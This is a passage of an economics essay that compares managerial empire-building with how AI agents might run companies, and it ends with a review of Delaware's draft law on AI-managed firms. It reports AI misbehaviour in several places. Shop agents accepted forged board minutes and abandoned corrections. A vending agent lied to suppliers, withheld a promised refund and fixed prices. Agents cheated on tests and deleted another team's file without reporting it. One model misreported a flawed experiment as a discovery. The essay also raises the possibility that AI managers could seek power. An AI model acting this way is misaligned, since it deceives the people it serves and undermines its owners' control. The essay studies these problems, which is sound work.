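Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. The price of crude oil rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Customers then used less oil, exploration became more expensive, and the companies had more refineries and reserves than they needed. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28 percent of the total for the top 200 companies in a business magazine's survey.

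Jensen argued that the oil industry should have shrunk and handed the money to shareholders. Instead it kept exploring, although estimates of the value of what it found ranged from under 60 cents to 90 cents for each dollar spent. The companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment.

The oil companies' managers may just have been wrong about future prices, and Jensen blamed some of the failed purchases on bad luck. But he cites evidence that investors had doubts at the time. Between 1975 and 1981, an oil company's share price tended to fall when it announced more spending on exploration, while other industrial companies' shares tended to rise when they announced more investment.

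### What companies did with windfalls

*What do firms do with cash windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) offers a better way to distinguish managers' bad motives from their bad forecasts. It studies companies that had won a large sum in a lawsuit about something in the past, such as a product they no longer made. The award gave a company cash but no new opportunities, so managers who served shareholders should have paid most of it out.

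Eleven of 110 companies met all the conditions. After taxes and legal costs, the median award was 22 percent of the company's assets. These companies had poor prospects, since the median company's market value was only 52 percent of the book value of its assets.

The median company did not raise its dividends. Over the next few years, it spent about as much on acquisitions as it had won. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a credit collection business. UNC Resources, which had mined uranium, went into pilot training. Most of the companies also borrowed more, which suggests that owners who rely on debt to restrain managers need to control how the borrowed money is used.

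Blanchard and colleagues compared the companies' spending on research, investment and acquisitions with putting the same money in an account that earned 10 percent. By their simplest measure, the median company was $31 million worse off after three years. Pennzoil, an oil company that had won $2.3 billion after costs from its rival Texaco, lost between $2 billion and $4 billion.

The top three executives' cash pay over the three years after an award was 84 percent higher at the median company than over the three years before. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that managers wanted their companies to survive and stay independent, with themselves in charge. This is a little different from wanting growth. The companies put little of the money into their existing businesses and closed some that were losing money. When they bought back shares, they often bought them from large outside shareholders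 who might have challenged the managers.

The three companies that made no significant acquisitions all merged with other companies within three years. A manager who wanted to stay independent may therefore have had a reason to spend the cash before it attracted a buyer. Eleven companies, many of them struggling, are not enough to establish how common such behaviour is, but they show what some managers do with money they have no good use for.

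### Acquisitions by companies with spare cash

Harford (1999), in *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions*, found that cash-rich firms were more likely to attempt acquisitions and to buy companies in other lines of business. Judging by share prices, cash-rich bidders destroyed seven cents of value for every dollar of excess cash they held. Operating performance also declined after their mergers.

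Harford saw this as support for Jensen, but later work casts doubt on that. Lie and Liu, in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions*, studied 2,785 acquisitions from 1985 to 2015, more than five times as many as Harford had. They also found that investors reacted worse to acquisitions by companies with more cash, but the link was statistically significant only when the buyer paid entirely in its own shares. If spare cash tempted managers into bad purchases, the harm should have been clearest in the deals that used the cash.

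Lie and Liu suggest that investors were reacting to the method of payment. A company that has plenty of cash but pays in shares probably thinks its shares are overpriced. They found no sign that cash led companies to make more acquisitions, and companies with more cash improved their operating performance more after an acquisition. *Cash-rich Acquirers Do Not Make Bad Acquisitions* also mentions sensible reasons to hold cash, which gives companies flexibility when they have trouble raising money and protects them against risks.

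Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, calculated that acquiring companies' shareholders lost $240 billion around the announcements of acquisitions between 1998 and 2001. They lost 12 cents for every dollar spent on acquisitions, compared with 1.6 cents in the 1980s. The total was so large because of a small number of acquisitions by companies with extremely high share prices, without which the acquirers' shareholders would have gained overall.

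A pension fund that held shares in both the buyer and the target would have lost less, because it would have received part of the purchase price. But the few worst deals also reduced the combined value of the two companies, so even that fund would have lost something. Taking away a manager's spare cash would not always have helped either. Lie and Liu point out that WorldCom, the telecommunications company, grew by paying for acquisitions with shares.

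The evidence that managers pursue growth for its own sake is strongest for companies with poor prospects and a lot of cash, and much weaker for companies in general. Many managers return cash to shareholders instead, and *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* describes public stock markets as dominated by companies that have reached the stage of doing so.

Some managers who are free to ignore shareholders choose an easier life over expanding the firm. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that when American states made takeovers harder, managers closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones. An AI manager would not need rest, so it would probably lack one motive that has kept some human managers from expanding.

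### Why an AI manager might want growth

An AI manager has no salary or social standing, so most of what Baumol and Jensen said about managers' motives does not apply to it. Writers on AI give other reasons to expect such a manager to pursue growth for its own sake.

Owners may give an AI manager a target, such as revenue, that is only a proxy for what they want. If the manufacturer's board in the pricing example above told an AI manager to maximise revenue and set no minimum profit, the manager would charge $50 and give up almost half the profit. It could reduce profit much further if it were free to advertise or buy other companies, because a firm can nearly always increase revenue by spending more than the extra revenue is worth.

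The board could improve the target by charging the manager for the capital it uses. With a charge of 8 percent, the $100 million plant that earns $5 million a year would show a loss of $3 million a year, and the manager would not build it. An AI manager that pursued revenue only because of its instructions would stop when the board changed them. The owners would have lost money because of a bad instruction, but they would still have effective control.

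More worryingly, the AI manager might have a long-term goal of its own. Money, factories and computers help with almost any such goal, which is why Christiano expects some AI systems to seek influence. Every dividend would leave the manager with fewer resources to pursue its goal. The executives in Blanchard and colleagues' sample probably kept cash partly because they liked being in charge, whereas an AI manager could keep it purely because it would help achieve that goal.

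This argument is weaker for goals an agent can complete. In Suleyman's test, an agent has to turn $100,000 into $1 million, and an agent that cared only about reaching that sum would have little use for a second million. The argument also fails if the manager's goal is to benefit the owners, because paying them when they want money would then be part of the goal.

Selection among firms could favour growth whatever goals their AI managers have. Firms that reinvest more of their profits tend to grow faster, so they may come to own most of the capital even if there are only a few of them at first.

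### Two firms after fifty years

Suppose two firms each start with $100 million and earn 10 percent a year on their capital. The first reinvests everything, so it grows by 10 percent a year. The second pays out half its profits and grows by 5 percent. After 50 years, the first has $100 million × 1.10⁵⁰, or about $11.7 billion, and the second has $100 million × 1.05⁵⁰, or about $1.1 billion. The first then holds about 91 percent of their combined capital.

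A firm that reinvests all its profits can outgrow one that pays out half, even if its investments earn less. If both start with equal capital, and the first earns 6 percent a year while the second earns 10 percent, the first will hold about 62 percent of their combined capital after 50 years. Selection for growth can therefore favour firms that invest at returns below their owners' cost of capital.

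But the reinvesting firm's owners have lost nothing if both firms earn 10 percent, as in the earlier case, and owners can also earn 10 percent elsewhere. If the paying firm's owners had invested all their dividends, they would have $11.7 billion in total, exactly as much as the reinvesting firm is worth. The only difference is that a single manager controls more of the reinvesting owners' money.

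The reinvesting firm's value to its owners depends on whether they can ever make it pay out. If they can do so whenever they like, they have simply saved their money, but if they never can, the firm will never pay them any of the $11.7 billion they have a claim on. They could try to sell their shares, though a buyer who understood this would pay only in the hope of reselling them.

Most owners would probably be somewhere in between. Suppose they start with full control but have a 2 percent chance each year of losing it for good. The chance that they still have it after 50 years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. If they wait until then to take their money, the expected value of their savings is 36 percent of what it would be with secure control. The reinvesting firm's share would be 91 percent in either case.

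The example also exaggerates how much capital one firm could gather. A firm that had grown more than a hundredfold would probably run out of projects that earned 10 percent. The owners of the firm that pays dividends could invest them in new firms, which would compete with the large one.

### Values that care only about expansion

In a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to whole populations. People spend time and resources on art, play and friendship. Beings that care about these things might gradually disappear if they had to compete with beings that spent everything on surviving and multiplying, even while technology kept advancing. Bostrom thought that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. In the example of the two firms, the dividends that owners spend on their own lives correspond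 to art and play.

One reply is that patient owners can copy the winning strategy by telling their AI managers to reinvest everything for now and spend the money later. Christiano discussed this in 2019 as the "strategy-stealing assumption". If the paying firm's owners had done this from the start, their firm would have kept pace with the other one, and they could have spent $11.7 billion after 50 years.

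Even owners who need money soon can hold shares in a firm that pays nothing out for 50 years, provided that shareholders will eventually be able to get the money out. A pension fund that has to pay pensions every month, for example, could sell some of its shares to more patient investors, who would pay a good price if they expected the firm to pay out eventually.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the limits of this reply in a 2025 talk about whether good values can survive competition. He imagined "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy later could not copy this strategy without destroying what it was saving. A business could face a milder version of this problem if a rival wore out its own machines and ran down its reserves to gain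 customers. Careful owners might also refuse to match competitors who lied or took reckless risks.

Carlsmith distinguishes this from a race that nobody wants. Two firms wasting money on such a race would both gain from agreeing to slow down, but an agent that valued expansion itself would have no reason to agree. He therefore thinks the best futures would probably require limits on this kind of competition, though he worries about the power somebody would need to enforce them. He also allows that a world of such agents might be less bleak than it sounds, since they would have to be intelligent and might be conscious.

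One reader replied that Carlsmith might be overstating the danger, because there was perhaps an 80 percent chance that whoever reached resources first could defend them easily. Property law similarly protects what companies own. The dividend-paying firm's capital grew more than elevenfold while its owners were paid every year. A much larger rival would harm those owners only if it could take or spoil what they had, for instance by outbidding them for land and energy or by using its wealth to change the law.

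Patience makes it harder to tell whether owners still have control, since a manager that is saving for them looks just like one that will never pay. The owners could find out sooner by asking for some of the money. If one firm paid out a tenth of its profits each year and an otherwise equal rival paid nothing, the first would hold about 39 percent of their joint capital after 50 years instead of half, but its owners would also have received the dividends. A manager that meant to keep the rest might pay small dividends to avoid suspicion, so the owners would learn more by occasionally demanding a sum large enough to interfere with its plans.

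## What AI agents have done when given a business or money to run

Since early 2025, a few companies have put AI agents in charge of small shops and modest sums of real money. These businesses are tiny compared with a manufacturer, but they provide some direct evidence about how an AI manager treats its owner. For each one, we can ask whether the agent served the goal its owner set, whether it departed from the owner's wishes in ways the owner could see, and who stepped in when it did.

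### The shop in Anthropic's office

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the best-known trial, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the trial with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety. They told the agent to make a profit by stocking popular products. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, looked for suppliers, set prices and messaged customers, while Andon Labs employees stocked the shelves.

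Claudius lost about a fifth of its roughly $1,000 in starting money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced an end to the discounts, but resumed them within days.

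The agent failed at its stated goal, as anyone could see from the accounts. Claudius lost money because it gave in to whoever was talking to it, in this case customers who wanted bargains. Unlike the managers of Jensen's oil companies, it didn't expand the business for its own sake or withhold money from its owner. The return of the discounts is more worrying for an owner, because a manager that accepts a correction and then drops it is hard to control, even if the cause is only forgetfulness.

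Results improved in the second phase, according to Anthropic's December 2025 update, *Project Vend*. The shop now ran on newer Claude models and had better records of its stock and costs. Anthropic also made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer a price. The shop began to make money, but legal problems and manipulation by customers continued, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. For example, the agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a large onion delivery months ahead, until a staff member mentioned that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

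Anthropic had also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive, to make Claudius stricter. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the chief executive approved roughly eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspected that the shop had become profitable despite its chief executive. The two agents probably shared a weakness because they ran on similar models. The result is discouraging for owners who hope to use one AI agent to watch another, though it is a single case with models that are now old.

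A version of the shop in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* did much worse. Reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Joanna Stern, a columnist at the newspaper, wrote in December 2025 that a colleague had shown the agents forged minutes in which the board suspended the AI chief executive's powers and halted all profit-making. The agents treated the minutes as genuine and went back to giving things away.

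These agents were willing to obey a board but could not tell the real one from an impostor. The owner can still lose control this way, because anyone who can write a convincing document can replace her instructions. This should be easier to fix than an AI manager ignoring its board, which is the main worry about AI managers. A company could have its AI manager accept policy changes only through a channel that outsiders cannot use, just as a bank requires more than a letter before it moves money.

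### A boutique and a café

Andon Labs then tried businesses with rent and staff. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop, Andon Market, opened on April 10, 2026, and Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. Luna chose what kind of shop to open, and Andon Labs said in a blog post quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market* that it gave the agent the space to "do whatever it wanted with it".

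Luna interviewed and hired its own staff, but it also muddled their schedules, left the windows empty and ordered far too many toilet seat covers. Soon after opening, it predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, and they were right. By September its $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, an average loss of $8,000 a month, and sales were far below the cost of the computing it used, according to an SFGate reporter whose account Slashdot reproduces. At that rate the remaining money would last until the following spring, or longer if much of the spending was on opening the shop.

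The clerk, Felix Carson, called Luna a "decent manager" who was flexible about time off, but also told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna kept asking him to pick up a loose coaster that was really an electrical cover in the floor. When it sent him to check something in the back, he sometimes stayed where he was to avoid leaving the shop unattended. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Luna had formal authority over Carson, but he had real authority over anything that required seeing the room.

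In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, and people had to remind it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended the dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out. Pandey also mentions that AI agents have trouble acting unless somebody prompts them. This is nearly the opposite of the fault that writers on AI fear most, which is a drive to expand.

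Andon Labs's café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a favourable account of the first two weeks. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) gave a gloomier one in May, citing Associated Press figures that showed the café had taken $5,700 in sales and used up more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget.

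Mona arranged the electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor tables. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the excess orders to Mona's limited working memory, which no longer included older orders.

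An owner who saw only the invoices might have thought Mona liked spending. We should be similarly careful about inferring an AI manager's aims from wasteful purchases in a larger firm, because a memory failure or a bad forecast may explain them better.

The café was still losing money in November. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days Mona's computing cost as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. Although an AI manager draws no salary, its computing costs may use up all of a very small business's income before the rent is due. Even so, a human manager would probably also have cost more than the café took in on such days.

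*Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) summarises Andon Labs's view that the best models could run vending machines at a profit by the end of 2025, and that the shop and café have improved with each better model but still lose money because of high rents and wages. In September 2026 the company opened Pion, the software used to run these businesses, to a waiting list of people who want an agent to run theirs. It accepts that many neglected AI-run businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring should come first.

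### What the owners did not try

Both shops had owners who watched closely. SFGate's reporter thought that people still had to approve every decision Luna made. That would protect the owner, but it would also make it hard to tell what Luna would have done alone. Anthropic removed this protection in a later experiment, in which agents traded goods for its staff. Anthropic says nobody stepped in once trading began, and the agents closed deals without checking with the people they represented. It ran the market four times, and people exchanged the goods in only one run. Staff could accept this arrangement because they risked only some of their belongings.

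A more important gap is that the trials hardly tested effective control, because the owners mostly wanted the same thing throughout. To test it, Andon Labs could tell Luna in its sixth month to stop adding products and return $20,000, then see whether it complied and whether it still did a month later. The closest test so far, over Claudius's discounts, went badly.

When Sherwood News asked Luna whether it should receive pay or shares for its work, Luna answered that Andon Labs had built it and therefore owned the outcome. That was the right answer, but a manager with other plans would have every reason to give it too, so it is weak evidence of Luna's intentions.

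None of these businesses has run for a year under one agent with the same owners, goals and model. Their assets would also be of little use to an agent that wanted power. A café with a few thousand dollars in the bank cannot buy a rival or deprive its shareholders of dividends. The trials therefore provide evidence about competence and honesty over weeks or months, but almost none about the case that matters to a pension fund, where an agent has run a large company for ten years and the directors have stopped reading its reports.

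### Skyfall's plan to double a company's revenue

Skyfall AI, a startup, plans to buy an existing company for up to $1 million and install an AI chief executive. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* describes the target as a very small company that sells software to other businesses. Skyfall wants to double the company's revenue in six months. Gizmodo reported in July 2026 that the AI would gradually take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations from people. People would still handle the legal tasks, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up the bank account and filing taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*.

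Six months from the announcement would be January 2027, but the six-month period starts only when Skyfall has a company to run. Its founders have promised to publish any failures.

The choice of target matters more here than it did at the café, because Baumol's theory applies directly. Suppose the company has annual revenue of $400,000 and profit of $100,000. The AI could spend $500,000 on advertising that brought in another $400,000 of sales. Revenue would double, but the profit would be gone even if the new customers cost nothing to serve. Skyfall would have met its goal and made its company worth less. It may have good reasons for choosing this target, since a young software company can gain from customers who stay for years, and doubled revenue is a better advertisement for Skyfall's own product. But an outside owner who copied the target without setting a minimum profit would be asking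 the AI for growth regardless of profit.

Even if the agent succeeded, the result might also not apply to other owners. Skyfall would be both the agent's vendor and the only shareholder, and its engineers could rewrite the agent whenever they disliked what it did. CalSTRS could not rewrite the manufacturer's AI manager.

### Trading with real money

It is easier to give an AI agent money to trade than a shop to run, because trading needs no staff or premises. In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade contracts on cryptocurrencies in a public contest called Alpha Arena. The models received the same market data and traded without human approval. When the contest ended in early November, the Chinese model Qwen3 Max had gained about 22 percent and DeepSeek's model about 5 percent. The other four had lost between about 31 and 63 percent, with OpenAI's GPT-5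 losing the most.

An owner who had split $60,000 equally among the six models would have ended with about $43,000. The results are too weak a basis for hiring Qwen3 Max, because the contest lasted less than three weeks and the contracts let the models bet with borrowed money, which makes both gains and losses larger. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that boards paid oil executives for luck even with years of results to examine, and a few weeks of cryptocurrency prices are much less informative.

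The contest was reassuring in that every trade was public, so the owner could see exactly what each agent had done with her money and could have withdrawn it. But she may not have been able to understand the reasons for the trades in time to save much of it.

### Serving the owner at other people's expense

Economists and computer scientists began testing AI agents for divided loyalty before anyone gave them shops to run. In 2023, Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson had agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 carry out a simple online shopping task for a person. Agents based on both models sometimes overrode what the person wanted. The models are now outdated, but the experiment showed that an agent could act on priorities from its training when its principal had different ones. Park later confirmed this with newer models, using business dilemmas.

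The opposite problem is an agent that serves its owner's stated goal too single-mindedly. Andon Labs found examples in Vending-Bench, its simulation of a vending machine business. An agent runs the business for a simulated year, which takes tens of thousands of steps. Andon Labs began work on the simulation in late 2024 to find out when AI systems could gather resources by themselves. Early models were very bad at running the business. One version of Claude came to believe that criminals had broken into its bank account, and tried to contact the FBI.

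By February 2026 the agents were much better at making money. Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year, and the model turned $500 into about $8,000 on average. It promised a customer a refund for an expired product, then decided not to pay it because every dollar counted. It falsely promised suppliers that it would buy only from them. In a version with several competing vending machines, it persuaded its rivals to match its prices.

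This agent did very well on the first of our three questions, because it was told to maximise a balance and it did. But it may not have done what an owner would want. Some owners would be content to keep the customer's money, at least until they considered their reputation. But agreeing on prices with competitors is a crime in the United States, and a pension fund could lose far more from a prosecution than it gained from higher snack prices. The bank balance looked excellent, so the owner would have to read the agent's messages to learn about any of this.

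It is hard to know how far these results apply to real businesses. Nobody lost real money in the simulation, and a model that suspected this might treat lying to a supplier like bluffing in a card game. The instruction to do whatever it took also encouraged ruthlessness, while Park's models, which had no such instruction, mostly stayed cautious. Together, the experiments suggest that an owner's wording can matter a great deal, and that an agent told only to make money may do so in ways its owner would have forbidden.

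### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Lying to suppliers may help an agent's owner, but "reward hacking", in which the agent finds a way to pass a check without doing the job, doesn't. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents do this in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

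Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent to 62.8 percent of runs. The last column of the table below is calculated from Gray Swan's rates, assuming that an agent does 20 similar tasks and that cheating on one does not change its chance of cheating on the next.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Chance of cheating at least once in 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 15% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 20% |
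| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Over 99% |

How often an AI model cheats depends heavily on its vendor, and an independent tester now measures this. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Their low rates suggest that developers can train most of the behaviour away, at least where testers know how to look for it. But an AI manager might do thousands of tasks a week, so even the best model in the table would cheat many times if those tasks offered as many opportunities as Gray Swan's scenarios, which they probably would not.

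Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a concern that the cheating on small tasks in these results might also be a sign of worse behavior later. Anthropic found some support for this in August 2026, when models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. An owner could reasonably decide against using a model because of a high cheating rate, but a low rate is weaker evidence of loyalty, since the runs were short and none gave the agent a company it could keep.

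Gray Swan's rates are for separate runs, but Luna and Mona delegated purchasing and customer messages to other agents (Fortune, 2026). Agents that work together may behave worse than agents that work alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents solved problems and could see a shared record of their teammates' work.

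A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they knew only that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. On new problems, with the record erased, 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed still cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen nothing.

Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 percent of the other agents that could still see it cheated. An owner who finds and reverses a bad decision may therefore also have to remove it from the records that other agents read, although she needs those records to find out what happened. Vaid's agents were solving set problems, and nobody has shown that fraud would spread the same way through a real firm's purchasing department.

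### Whether the work is good enough

An AI manager could be honest and still do the job badly. The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing charts, using the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of those standards on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye would count anything below 100 percent as a failed task, because somebody has to find and fix the faults. Epoch had already dropped one simple charting task from the test after Fable 5.1 became good enough to take it over.

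A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated least in Gray Swan's test, so owners can't infer from a low cheating rate that a model can do the job well.

The models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, and worst on those that required judgment. This makes them poorly suited to a chief executive's job, but better suited to the purchasing and pricing work below it. They also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, so a board that asks an AI manager whether to bring back a human one may get a biased answer.

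In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. An AI manager could similarly price a product too high and then report to the board that customers no longer wanted it. Even if the manager did not intend to deceive them, directors with no other source of information might close the factory.

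## What powers the law leaves to the owner of an AI-run company

Directors would still have the legal right to overrule an AI manager that gave them a misleading report. American law gives human directors that right in every ordinary corporation, however much of the work they delegate. But lawyers are now designing companies that AI agents would run without a board, and the owners of those companies would have quite different powers from those of today's shareholders.

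### Directors must be people

Shareholders of a Delaware corporation elect its directors, who must be human beings rather than companies or programs. Fagan finds the same limit across the United States. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state laws, lets shareholders do without a board if they all agree, but they then control the company themselves.

The rule puts a human at the top but doesn't ensure that the human knows much. Directors may rely on subordinates in good faith, and courts rarely second-guess their business decisions. Fagan expects the directors' job to shrink as AI improves. Suppose a company sells tax advice from a program that updates itself whenever the tax code changes. Directors might now need human specialists to check the updates. Once the program was better than the specialists, directors could probably meet their duties by making sure it stayed better,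 perhaps just by confirming that the company had the latest version. The legal scholar Katja Langenbucher, whom Fagan cites, argues that boards must keep some discretion to overrule an AI, though a board could keep that discretion without ever using it.

Fagan's standard suits tax advice, where somebody can check whether an answer is right, much better than it suits a decision about new plants. An AI manager could be better than any human at building plants and still want more of them than the shareholders do, and a test of its ability would not reveal this.

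### Companies without members

A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible than a corporation. It needs no board, and its owners, called members, can run it largely as they like under a contract called an operating agreement. In a 2015 article, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that this flexibility could leave a company under the control of software alone. A person forms an LLC, signs an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a certain program's decisions, and then withdraws. The company then has no members, but it still exists and the program still directs it.

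The main obstacle is a rule in the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, another template for state laws, that dissolves an LLC after 90 days in a row without members. Fagan points out that the act lists the grounds for dissolution that an operating agreement cannot change, such as fraud and illegality, and that the 90-day rule is not among them. A founder could therefore apparently override the rule in the operating agreement. New York's law allows 180 days, or another period if the agreement sets one.

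Fagan nevertheless thinks that the law probably prohibits companies without human managers, and that their status after 90 days is uncertain. A court might well decide that legislators meant the grace period to give heirs time to find a new member, not to let a company exist permanently without people. The same method works even less well for a partnership, which the law has traditionally defined as an association of at least two persons. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has also said that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. This objection is weaker against Bayern's version, in which a person starts the LLC.

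If Bayern is right, such a company would not even have a nominal owner. Nobody would hold the residual claim, so profits would accumulate under the program's control. Fagan worries that people would create ownerless AI systems to avoid tax, and proposes using old property rules to find owners for them. He imagines a company, Parent, that tells an AI agent to generate profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the agent sets up a second company and sells medical software based on inventions it found while working for Parent. Under the doctrine of accession, which gives a calf to the cow's owner, Parent would own the second company. An AI system that nobody could trace to an owner would go to the first person to take control of it.

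Parent's legal claim looks strong, but Fagan says Parent could take over the second company only if it learned what had happened and had access to the code. Without that access, Parent could win title in court and still be unable to control the company.

### Delaware's draft bill

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated June 2, would create a new kind of business, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). Each AIC would be managed by an AI agent and have exactly one member. At first AICs could operate only in a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which a state committee chooses the participants and can exempt them from particular rules. The table compares the member with a shareholder on the five powers that an owner's control depends on.

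| Power | Shareholder in a Delaware corporation | Member of an AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Know | Receives regular reports | May read every record the company keeps |
| Understand | Depends on what the board explains | Has a summary of the AI's structure, abilities and training |
| Instruct | Makes proposals, usually non-binding | May change the operating agreement, the company's purpose and the AI itself |
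| Dismiss | Elects directors, who choose the managers | Designates the AI manager |
| Withdraw | Sells shares, but the board decides on dividends | May order a payout, sell the whole company or close it |

On paper, the member is far stronger in every row. The AI manager must make a signed record of each of its actions, and the operating agreement binds it whether or not it signs. The member may alter the AI's training without amending the agreement, as long as the summary stays accurate. This would be a remarkable power over a human executive, but most owners would rent their AI from a vendor, which might not let them alter its training.

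The bill also closes the gap that Bayern found. An AIC without a member dissolves, and the operating agreement cannot say otherwise.

The member's power to instruct the AI manager has limits. Owning the company does not make her its agent, so ownership alone would not let her sign a contract for it. The AI manager runs the business, and the agreement cannot change that. It is unclear whether she could still require her own approval for, say, every purchase above $1 million, because such a rule might count either as an instruction the manager has to follow or as an attempt to take over its job.

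No clause expressly allows the member to remove the AI manager, but her right to designate one seems to imply that power. If the company has no manager, she must name a new AI agent within 30 days and run the business herself in the meantime. If she does not name one in time, a creditor or a state official could ask a court to dissolve the company. So a member who wanted people to run the business could not keep it as an AIC.

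### Taking the money out

Under the bill, either the member or the AI manager may decide to pay money out, so the manager cannot block a payout just by disagreeing. The power to order a payout is the most valuable right for an owner who fears needless expansion. Shareholders in the oil companies that Jensen criticised did not have it.

The AI manager could still make a payout impossible by spending the company's cash. An AIC may not pay out money if doing so would leave it without adequate capital. Among other conditions, its assets must exceed its debts plus a minimum set by the state, and its cash must at least equal that minimum. Suppose an AIC has assets of $10 million, including $3 million in cash, owes $4 million, and has a minimum of $1 million. If it meets the other conditions, the member can take out $2 million. But if the AI manager has spent $2 million of the cash on machines,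 the member can take out nothing, even though the company's total assets are the same. She would have to sell something first or close the company. A standing instruction to pay out all spare cash every month would protect her better than an occasional demand.

The member must also contribute whatever money is needed to keep the company adequately capitalised, and its creditors can enforce this duty. If the AIC in the example lost a lawsuit and owed another $8 million, its debts would be $12 million, and she would have to add more than $3 million. Yet the bill also provides that being a member does not by itself make her liable for the company's debts. A court would have to reconcile the two provisions. If it enforced the duty to contribute strictly, an AI manager could cost the company's owner more than she had invested, which does not normally happen to shareholders in a corporation.

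The owner could also lose her protection in other ways, such as by allowing business that she should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. She could reduce this risk by describing the purpose broadly, but a broad description would restrain the AI less.

The bill also makes the member owe the company the duties of loyalty and care that directors normally owe a corporation, and no clause gives the AI manager the same duties. Since only the member may sue in the company's name, it is unclear who would enforce her duties while the company can pay its debts.

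### Shareholders one level up

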